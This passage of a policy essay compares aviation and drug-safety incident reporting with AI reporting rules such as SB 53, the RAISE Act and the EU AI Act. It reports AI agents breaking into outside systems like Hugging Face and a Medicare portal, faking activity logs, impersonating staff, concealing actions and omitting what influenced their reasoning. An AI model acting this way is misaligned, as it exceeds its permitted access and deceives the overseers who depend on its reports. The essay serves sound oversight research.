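| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August (up to 54 days) | 11 September (84 days) | Information Age |
| Epoch AI's website, first episode | 20 October | Epoch AI, before the next morning | The next morning | TecnoAndroid |

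An outside party detected the problem quickest, but only because many agents attacked a technically skilled organisation at once. The police received a single form in an inbox, which gave them no such warning. Drift is much more like the police case, because if an assistant's emails went from mostly approved to mostly unapproved over a year, each recipient would still get one ordinary email at a time.

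These delays don't show how long incidents usually stay hidden, because nobody can measure the delay for incidents that haven't been found. OpenAI was still working through its backlog in September. In *What Also Happened*, the commentator thezvi quotes a notice in which the company said it had told dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour so far and was still identifying others. The cases also come from tests and a developer's internal work, where the company holds the full transcript and nobody had bought the agent. A customer's agent might leave fewer records that anyone is entitled to read.

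### Whether an agent could report itself

The agent is the only participant present at every step, so it seems like the natural counterpart of the pilot. A developer could instruct it to report whenever it exceeded its task, but the first difficulty is that it might not recognise when it had.

Sometimes the model itself notices a problem. In one of the cybersecurity tests that went wrong, an Anthropic research model failed to reach its fictional target, searched thousands of real systems and broke into a company's application. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how, during part of the run, the model concluded that the account it had reached had "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge", the exercise it was supposed to be doing, and stopped. But it did not report the breach, which Anthropic discovered later when it reviewed transcripts.

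In other runs, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. An agent that believes it is still in an exercise won't recognize any overreach to report. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police seems to have been in a similar position. Search Engine Journal relays Anthropic's view that the model was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, so a more honest model would have made the same mistake and reported nothing.

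A model that recognised it had overreached might still not report it accurately. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and leaving out a hint is much less serious than hiding an unauthorised payment. But the experiment shows that a model can leave out what influenced it even when nobody has given it a reason to.

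More recent tests also cover agents concealing their actions. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic built these cases to learn how such failures happen, so they don't show how often agents do these things in real work. According to TechRadar, researchers in a separate study examined activity inside Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and detected signals associated with concealment that did not always appear in the model's answers.

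The Epoch AI episode came close to a field trial of whether agents would report on themselves. After noticing the agents, Epoch AI gave them a channel for writing directly to its employees, which an agent could have used to disclose what it was doing. The agents sent 487 messages, and TecnoAndroid reports that in some they posed as Epoch AI staff or as engineers with an interest in the test data. Trajectory Labs had told these agents never to give up, and an agent with ordinary instructions might have used the channel better. But operators would most need to trust reports from agents under pressure to finish a task.

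The best evidence for self-reporting comes from OpenAI. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate account of whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded that account only for honesty, so admitting a fault could not lower the model's score for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI put the average chance that the model would break an instruction and not admit it at 4.4%.

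That is encouraging, but the figure is a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in 10% of runs, for example, 4.4% would mean that it failed to report nearly half of its misbehaviour. That would still be better than drug safety monitoring, where 94% of reactions go unreported. But the model reported its misbehaviour because the researchers asked it to after every answer, whereas pilots report without being asked.

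A pilot reports partly because the same hazard could kill her or a colleague next time, and partly because reporting can protect her from a penalty. An agent has no licence to lose and won't be hurt by the next failure. Many agents start each task with no memory of the last one, so even an agent that could learn from its own report would usually never see it. Its training may also discourage reporting. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude gets stuck on a task and looks for a way past the limit when it should give up. By the time a model trained to get past obstacles could report crossing a limit, it has already treated that limit as an obstacle.

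An agent may not need a motive to report, since investigators rely on aircraft flight recorders, which have none. A developer could require a short account after every task and train the model to write it accurately. But unlike a flight recorder, which works independently of the pilot's judgement, the account would come from the same model that misjudged its limits. Having a second model check the transcript would reduce that problem, though the second model would then be one of the developer's monitors.

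To track drift, the operator could ask the agent to list the consequential actions it took without approval, whether or not they were permitted. This is a simpler question than whether it did anything wrong. The office assistant that sent 14 emails unprompted would list all 14, even if neither it nor its user thought anything had gone wrong. The operator could then check the list against the outgoing mail, whereas nobody can check a pilot's memory of a misheard clearance this way.

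## Mandatory and voluntary channels, and where the threshold lies

An operator with a list of its AI agent's unapproved actions still has to decide whether to show it to anyone. American drug law makes reporting a suspected reaction voluntary for doctors and patients but mandatory for the company that sells the drug. The company has staff for this work and a financial reason to withhold reports. A duty on doctors would be hard to enforce because the regulator would have to prove that a doctor had suspected the drug and not reported it.

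### One report from a clinic to the FDA

Suppose a 58-year-old woman starts a new diabetes drug and is hospitalized six weeks later with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. Her doctor suspects the drug and calls the manufacturer on 1 March. The company now has the four elements of a valid report: a reporter, a patient, a reaction and a product. It must then apply two tests from the federal rule, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*.

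A reaction is "serious" if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. The reaction here qualifies because of the hospital stay. Other events can qualify on medical judgement if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

A reaction is "unexpected" if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. In the rule's example, hepatic necrosis is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, because necrosis is more severe.

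The company must report a reaction that passes both tests to the FDA within 15 calendar days, so this report is due by 16 March. The company doesn't have to decide first whether the drug caused the reaction, and sending the report is not an admission that it did. If the hospital forwards a biopsy result on 20 March, the company has until 4 April to send it to the FDA.

If the label had already listed hepatic necrosis, the case would have gone into a periodic report with all the minor reactions. Companies file these reports every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. Because the annual report is due 60 days after the anniversary of approval, a listed reaction recorded at the start of a reporting year can take 14 months to reach the FDA.

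The 15-day period starts when the company receives the information, which could give companies a reason not to look for it. The rule therefore also requires them to promptly review information from any source, including foreign sales and scientific journals, and to keep their records for ten years. If a company fails to report or to keep records, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug.

In the European Union, Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires companies to report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, wherever in the world it occurred and whether or not it was expected. Companies have 90 days to report non-serious suspected reactions that occur in the EU. A serious reaction that is already well known therefore reaches the European database quickly, while in the United States it can wait for the periodic report.

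### Accidents and lesser events in aviation

In aviation, whether a report is mandatory depends more on the event than on who reports it. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, of any accident, meaning a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between boarding and getting off. The operator must also immediately report any of a list of specific failures, such as a fire in flight. Crews can choose to report most lesser events to ASRS. The United crew that descended too early in October 1974 had not had an accident under this definition, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

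In both fields, the events that must be reported are ones an outsider can verify afterwards. A hospital keeps a record of an admission, and an inspector can examine a bent wing. An official who learns of either can ask why no report arrived and impose a penalty. Nobody can prove that a pilot felt uneasy about an approach, so a duty to report unease would be unenforceable. A voluntary scheme can accept vague or minor reports because it never has to punish anyone for leaving them out.

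Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on systems in other sectors to recommend a combination of approaches for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026). It says that information sharing with government can be informal and shaped by what both sides find useful, whereas incident reporting is a formal notification.

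### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires "frontier developers" to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). Members of the public may also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, according to the text of the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack.

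The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the second is loss of control of a model. Each of these counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

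It is uncertain which companies SB 53 covers. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only xAI and OpenAI as frontier developers from public information.

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that first passed had a category close to autonomy, which covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that RAISE Act co-author Alex Bores, California's Scott Wiener and a legislator from Illinois have since asked developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development. Illinois has a newer law that requires outside safety auditors.

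The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, sets out the definition, under which an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
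- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice, which OpenAI and others have signed, sets the deadlines. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the code also requires signatories to monitor the media for incidents and give users and third parties a clear way to report them.

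| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
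| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incident, on terms close to California's | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the department's AI office |
| AI Act, general-purpose models; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | No general duty to publish |
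| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days by severity, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office | No general duty to publish |
| AI Act, high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | Providers; businesses using the system tell the provider first | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish |

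California's 15-day deadline matches the American drug rule, and both start only when the company knows about the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the intrusion by 12 August, so under a 15-day deadline Australia would have learned of it by 27 August, about two weeks sooner than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to notice the intrusion.

OpenAI has asked California to address that earlier stage. In August 2026 it called for SB 53 to require that models be monitored during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

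### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI made that request after the most serious incident known so far. In July 2026 it was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model could hack. It had removed the safeguards that normally block dangerous activity and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

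On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative committee hearing on the attack that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This follows fairly clearly from the statute, since nobody was hurt, which rules out the injury categories, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category, deception, is less clear-cut. METR, a research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exercise tested their hacking and arguably was not designed to provoke them into misleading OpenAI. METR published its findings more than two weeks after Snow spoke, so he may not have known about the logs. However, the state would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make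 every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. The suit alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. He also said the company had failed to give details of dozens of others, Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI replied that every major developer has the same problem and that it had been open about its own. The case shows that a state can act against a company that has not broken an incident-reporting rule, but only after learning of the event some other way.

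In Europe, OpenAI did notify the Commission, which had confirmed receiving the notice by 23 July, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The duty to report already applied, although the AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until 2 August. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

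OpenAI's notice does not prove it had to send one, since a company might notify a regulator out of caution. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. In October the AI Office demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The first notice therefore mattered mainly because it gave the regulator a reason to ask questions, rather than as a full account.

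### Two incidents without injuries

Two milder incidents are harder to classify under the European rule. Four researchers who investigated the German wiki that agents were using as a message board counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Hennis, who works for a training company, finds that this fits none of the Act's four outcomes. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and filling a dormant wiki with messages hardly counts as serious harm to property.

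It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki anyway. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman confirming on 7 September that an incident report had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the company had not reported the wiki. The spokesman declined to say when the report came, so both articles could be right if OpenAI sent it only after Reuters published the story.

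The Euractiv article mainly concerns a different case, in which OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks. The Commission had received no formal report. A threshold based on harm gives OpenAI little reason to find out quickly which account is right.

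All of these are far more dramatic than autonomy drift. If hundreds of agents can break into another company without triggering California's duty, an office assistant that gradually stops asking before it sends emails will not trigger it. Europe's definition probably wouldn't cover the assistant either, unless one of those emails caused serious harm or breached someone's rights.

### Near misses and internal use

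GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed lower thresholds in September 2026. Its brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies, government testers and the developers' own announcements. Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also calls for independent investigation of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on which data developers must keep, and follow-up to ensure they fix the fault.

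The proposal on internal use would change less in California than it appears. SB 53's reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the law mostly because it injured nobody, so a rule that added internal incidents but kept the same injury test would still not have covered it.

Including near misses would be a larger change. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) supports a similar scope, as it defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm. It also notes that, as of July 2025, people working on AI had not agreed on a definition.

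One objection is that developers would send far too many reports. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a day and its controls block one dangerous step in every 100,000 tasks. That makes 100 near misses a day, or about 3,000 a month. Four such developers would produce more reports than ASRS receives from all of American aviation. This worry led Gailmard and colleagues to start with severe incidents.

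Somebody also has to pay for people to read the reports and for engineers to write up each case. Stanford HAI argues that adverse-event systems need not be very expensive, and the cost depends heavily on the design. A one-line entry generated automatically from a log costs almost nothing, but it would lack the explanation that makes an ASRS report useful.

Vagueness is the most serious objection. The federal definition of a near miss relies on "reasonably foreseeable" risk, which two honest companies could interpret very differently. The one that reported fewer near misses might have safer agents or might just read the definition more narrowly. Regulators could not easily tell which, or prove that a company had broken the rule. Companies may also hide near misses if disclosure brings only punishment, as an opinion article in Independent Australia warns. Kara suggests trying out legal protection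 for early reports.

Drug law offers a partial answer to these objections. The FDA accepts reports of minor reactions but doesn't require them within 15 days, so many routine cases need not delay urgent ones. An AI rule could likewise require quick reports when an agent reaches an outside party's systems without permission, and batched reports of blocked attempts. A blocked attempt can also meet the requirement that it be checkable later if the rule defines it by a record, such as "the agent tried to contact a computer outside its permitted list and the network refused." An auditor can look that up if the developer had to keep the log.

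The case for reporting unauthorised access to outsiders' systems seems strong even when it happens in a test. The Medicare agency and Hugging Face were real organisations, and their interest in knowing about the access did not depend on whether the agent was on sale. The case for mandatory reporting of near misses is weaker unless the rule stays narrow. Even a good rule would miss drift that users permit.

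### What developers disclose by choice

The federal guidance of October 2026, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, asks developers to meet their legal duties first and then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to two government centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without authority and why, since an ordinary cybersecurity report would cover only the damage to the computer system. This focus would make them similar to ASRS reports.

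The guidance also asks developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and give them timelines and transcripts. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should publish details, where appropriate, as early as feasible. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report to the developer. This would help an organisation like Epoch AI, which knew it was under attack, more than it would help the Philadelphia police, who did not know a model had written to them.

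None of this is compulsory, but the National Law Review article predicts that courts and insurers will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the document for mainly addressing organisations that train or test agents. He notes that none of the victims was doing either when the agents reached them. His company sells protection to such organisations, but his point about the document's audience is fair.

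He counts about 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is over 80. Bonta also arrived at 80, apparently for OpenAI alone. Without a shared definition of an incident, readers can't tell whether the two men are counting the same things.

OpenAI began a disclosure scheme in September, shortly after it confirmed Reuters' report on the wiki. It admitted that it should have disclosed incidents more systematically and more often, and it published six previously undisclosed incidents from the preceding six months, including cases of models withholding information from users or making it up. Hospodářské noviny, a Czech newspaper, quotes the company as preferring to disclose an incident even when its significance is uncertain. OpenAI accepts that some of these incidents will turn out to be random and not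 part of a trend.

This is a strength, because a mandatory rule could hardly require a company to report something whose importance nobody yet understands. The Future of Life Institute had previously looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at the main American developers and found none. But OpenAI chooses what to publish and can stop at any time. Readers can also infer little from six incidents in six months about how common such behaviour is, since they don't know how many cases the company examined or left out.

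NIST plans to update its main incident-response guidance and study what AI reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One possible new section would cover malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm. Drift without harm does not fit easily there either.

### Reports that need no incident

Unlike a duty to report incidents, a duty to report every quarter applies even when nothing has happened. Quarterly reporting also meets the requirement for a trigger that an outsider can check, because anyone can see whether a report arrived by the due date.

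The drug rules show why drift would end up in such a report. Suppose an AI assistant's label listed sending routine emails without asking as something it sometimes does. Each such email would be expected and non-serious. If the assistant later sent ten times as many, each one would still be expected, because the FDA's test compares only the kind and severity of a reaction with the label, not how often it happens.

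The FDA once had a rule for that problem, which required companies to watch for a significant increase in how often people reported a known serious reaction and to send the agency an urgent report if they found one. The agency revoked the rule in June 1997 (FDA, 1997). Such a duty is hard to apply because reports can also rise when more people use the drug or doctors are more diligent, and someone has to decide how large a rise is significant. A 15-day duty to report "a significant increase in autonomy" would have the same defects, and it would also lack an agreed way to measure autonomy.

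The eCFR's *§ 314.81 Other postmarketing reports* also requires a company to send the FDA a field alert when it learns of certain faults in a drug it has distributed, such as contamination or a batch that fails its approved specification. This applies even if no patient has taken the drug. Something similar could work for an AI product if the developer had stated in advance that, for example, the assistant would send no more than 5% of emails without approval. Exceeding that limit would then be a checkable event. But developers do not publish specifications of this kind, and one that did would have a reason to set the limit high.

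SB 53 already contains a periodic reporting duty that does not depend on an incident. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). But the summaries cover only catastrophic risk and only use inside the company, so they would leave out the customer's email assistant on both counts. The law also keeps the summaries from the public.

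A periodic report designed to track drift would need different contents. For each type of consequential action, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the developer could report the share its agents took without approval and how that compared with the previous release. The developer would also have to report how many users had turned off approval prompts, since that alone can raise the share. The periodic reports that drug companies send the FDA include a history of what the company did in response to earlier adverse reactions, and an AI report could likewise include what the developer did in response to earlier rises in the share.

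The FDA's timetable would need some adjustment for AI, because an AI product may behave differently after every release. The FDA requires less frequent reports after three years, on the reasonable assumption that a drug stays the same while doctors learn more about it. It can reinstate quarterly reports after it approves a major change to a drug. Similarly, it would make sense to require a report with each major release of an AI product, as well as on fixed dates.

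Periodic reports are hard to check because the company writes them about itself and there is no outside event to contradict it. A developer could meet every deadline by resubmitting the same text. It could also change the definition of a "consequential action" between reports, so that the share of unapproved actions appeared to stay level while its agents did more without approval. A regulator would need to fix the definitions in advance and be able to inspect the underlying records, as the FDA can inspect the raw data that drug companies must keep for ten years.

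Users might also object that they never asked anyone to count how they use their software. Totals for a whole product reveal little about any one person, but someone has to classify each action to produce them. This classification is more intrusive than reporting a break-in, and harder to justify when users wanted most of the actions.

Periodic reports suit gradual drift in AI autonomy better than requirements to report individual incidents do. They can show a rise in what a product does unasked, even if the rise harmed nobody and no single user noticed it. A sensible scheme would keep both, with a short deadline for reporting that an agent has broken into somebody else's systems and a regular report on how much the product does unasked.

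## Confidentiality and limited immunity for those who report

A law can make a developer report that its agent broke into someone else's systems, but making an engineer explain the careless setting that let the agent out is much harder. ASRS gets pilots to explain careless mistakes by protecting them from the consequences. The protection consists of several separate promises, and an AI scheme could adopt some without the others.

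Anonymity means that nobody, including the custodian, knows who sent the report. Under confidentiality, the custodian knows but doesn't tell. Immunity from penalty, which lawyers call "transactional immunity", means that the authority won't punish the reporter for the event, even if it learns of the event some other way. Protection from use as evidence, which they call "use immunity", is narrower, because the authority can still punish the reporter if it builds its case without the report.

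### One pilot's report to NASA

In *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, 2026), Gabriel Accascina, who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes flying through the corner of the restricted airspace around a busy Californian airport and reporting it to ASRS. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out.

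A pilot can file a report on paper or online. One section of the form, the identity strip, holds the details that identify the reporter, and the rest describes what happened. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with copies to the FAA, and leaves the reporter's name on them. NASA therefore tells people not to send such reports to ASRS.

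Accascina's report involved neither, so it would have gone to the analysts. Two analysts read each report within three to five days, according to a NASA presentation (2021). Each analyst has at least ten years' experience in a field such as flying or air traffic control. If something is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter. In 1979 the analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those, so roughly one report in nine led to a conversation.

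A fully anonymous scheme could not make these calls. ASRS reporters have been willing to identify themselves from the start. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, by Billings, Lauber and colleagues, records that the system received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Of these, 1,407 were relevant to safety, and over 99% of those identified the sender. This suggests that reporters trusted NASA, but they also had to give a name to get their proof of filing.

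The strip is the reporter's proof of filing. Once the analyst has no more questions, NASA stamps it with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. Reynard, who was the director of ASRS in the mid-1990s, wrote at the time in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the envelope also contained a letter of thanks, blank forms and the latest newsletter. After NASA returns the strip, it can't identify the reporter even if someone demands the name, so the confidential report has become anonymous.

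The analyst also deletes the names of people and companies, aircraft numbers and anything else that could identify the reporter. This takes judgement, since a description of the only night flight into a small airport could identify the crew without naming anyone. NASA combines reports from different people about the same event. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

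### What the FAA promises, and what it leaves out

A federal regulation, *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, prohibits the FAA from using ASRS reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are accidents and crimes.

The immunity from penalty has a weaker legal basis. It appears in an advisory circular, numbered 00-46F, which itself states that it does not have the force of law. Under this document, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine a person or suspend their certificate for a violation that meets four conditions:

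- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the qualifications or competence to hold the certificate.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in any enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

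A revision in December 2011 added the alternative starting date for the 10 days. Before that, a mechanic whose error came to light a month later had already missed the deadline, as an aviation lawyer explains in Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. A similar rule for AI would need the same flexibility, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The words "should have" also matter, because without them a developer could put off its deadline indefinitely by never reading its transcripts.

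Filing a report doesn't erase the violation. If radar had shown Accascina's aircraft inside the airspace, the FAA could have opened a case from the radar record and recorded a finding that he broke the rules. It could not have used his report, and under its policy it would have imposed no fine or suspension. If he strayed again within five years of that finding, he would no longer qualify for this waiver of penalties. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

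### Drug reports name the product

American drug reporting also protects people's identities. Under the federal rule that sets the 15-day deadline, companies identify each patient by a code instead of a name, and the FDA does not release the names of patients, health professionals or hospitals to the public. With narrow exceptions, another regulation, 21 CFR 20.63, bars the FDA and manufacturers from identifying voluntary reporters when someone demands the records, for example in a lawsuit over the drug.

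The drug's name remains public, because otherwise nobody could link the drug to a reaction. Doctors rarely need immunity, since prescribing an approved drug that turns out to cause a reaction normally doesn't break any rules. The manufacturer gets no immunity, and patients can still sue it.

ASRS also left out the product at first. Pilots' and controllers' organisations asked for changes before they would recommend the scheme to their members in 1976, and the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. FAA notes say the makes and models stayed out until 1995. Readers could still learn how a crew had misunderstood a clearance, which might happen in any cockpit. But detecting autonomy drift requires comparing one release of a product with the next, and a report that omits both the product and the release is almost useless for this.

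### The argument for immunity

The argument for immunity is that the person who made a mistake knows things about it that nobody else does, but fear of punishment keeps that person silent. Immunity would remove the fear while weakening deterrence only slightly. By this reasoning, a regulator that wants fewer accidents should offer immunity in exchange for reports.

Much of the evidence comes from a dispute in 1979, when Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver of penalties. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reconstructs the dispute from congressional hearings and letters. The witnesses had a stake in the outcome, since pilots' groups wanted to keep their protection and the FAA wanted its powers back.

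Bond said that his regional directors had unanimously found nothing significant in ASRS that they did not already know. But about 70% of the reports disclosed human errors, and a NASA official said that some reporters admitted to mistakes they had told nobody else about. In one case, a controller gave a pilot flying by sight on a moonless night near Las Vegas permission to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot was worried about the mountains and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. Even if the regional directors already knew about the problem, the FAA changed its procedures only after NASA alerted it.

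The evidence that fear of enforcement discourages reporting is plausible but thin. The FAA acknowledged when it opened its own programme in 1975 that many incidents might go unreported because of this fear. An earlier scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971, stopped offering immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall, and his source is testimony from people who were arguing for immunity. Fear also can't explain every report or every failure to report, since about 42% of ASRS reports involve no infraction, according to AOPA, the association of aircraft owners and pilots.

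The terms for reporting changed twice, so the number of reports should show whether immunity removes the fear of reporting. The FAA offered a waiver of penalties for a year with little response, so immunity alone had not persuaded pilots. In April 1976 NASA took over the scheme, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. Reports now went to an agency that couldn't punish the people who sent them and promised not to pass on their names. But pilots' and controllers' organisations began recommending the scheme at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from each change.

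Bond had to settle for a compromise that kept the waiver but narrowed it from July 1979. Until then, one report had protected everyone involved in an event, and the FAA had stopped investigating as soon as it learned that a report existed. Afterwards, only people who had filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation could qualify, and the FAA could complete its investigation.

Reporting increased after the change. ASRS had received over 17,000 reports by then, according to the FAA, or about 5,300 a year. By the mid-1990s Reynard counted over 297,000, which means around 280,000 came in during the sixteen years after the change. That is 17,500 a year, more than three times the earlier rate. The annual figure later reached 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and AOPA gives 94,302 for 2017.

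The new terms also gave people a reason to send more reports, so the growth in reporting doesn't mean that immunity hardly matters. Before 1979, if a captain and first officer misread a clearance, one report covered both. Afterwards, each needed their own. Eisenbraun predicted that this could keep the total up while changing what people reported. More flights and easier filing probably added to the growth too. The scheme survived a narrower waiver, but the figures don't show what would have happened with no waiver.

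Reynard thought that an incident reporting scheme might conceivably succeed without immunity from penalty, but that protection from use as evidence was essential. The jump in 1976 and the experience of air traffic controllers both fit that view. Most controllers work for the FAA, which is therefore both their regulator and their employer. They sent far more reports after they got a voluntary programme of their own, and ASRS officials found these more candid and detailed (Rosenkrans, 2012). Still, a neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality are not always enough. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that only 23 of about 800 companies took part in a similar scheme that NASA runs for American railways.

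Bond had figures to support his argument about deterrence. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the waiver blocked another 116, so more than a quarter of potential cases went unpunished. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the count. He found that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had lost its chance to act by failing to check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. He traced another 40% to deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. That would leave fewer than 40 cases blocked by the waiver itself. ASRS managers also examined some 3,300 enquiries that the FAA had made in 1978 and found a matching report for only 175.

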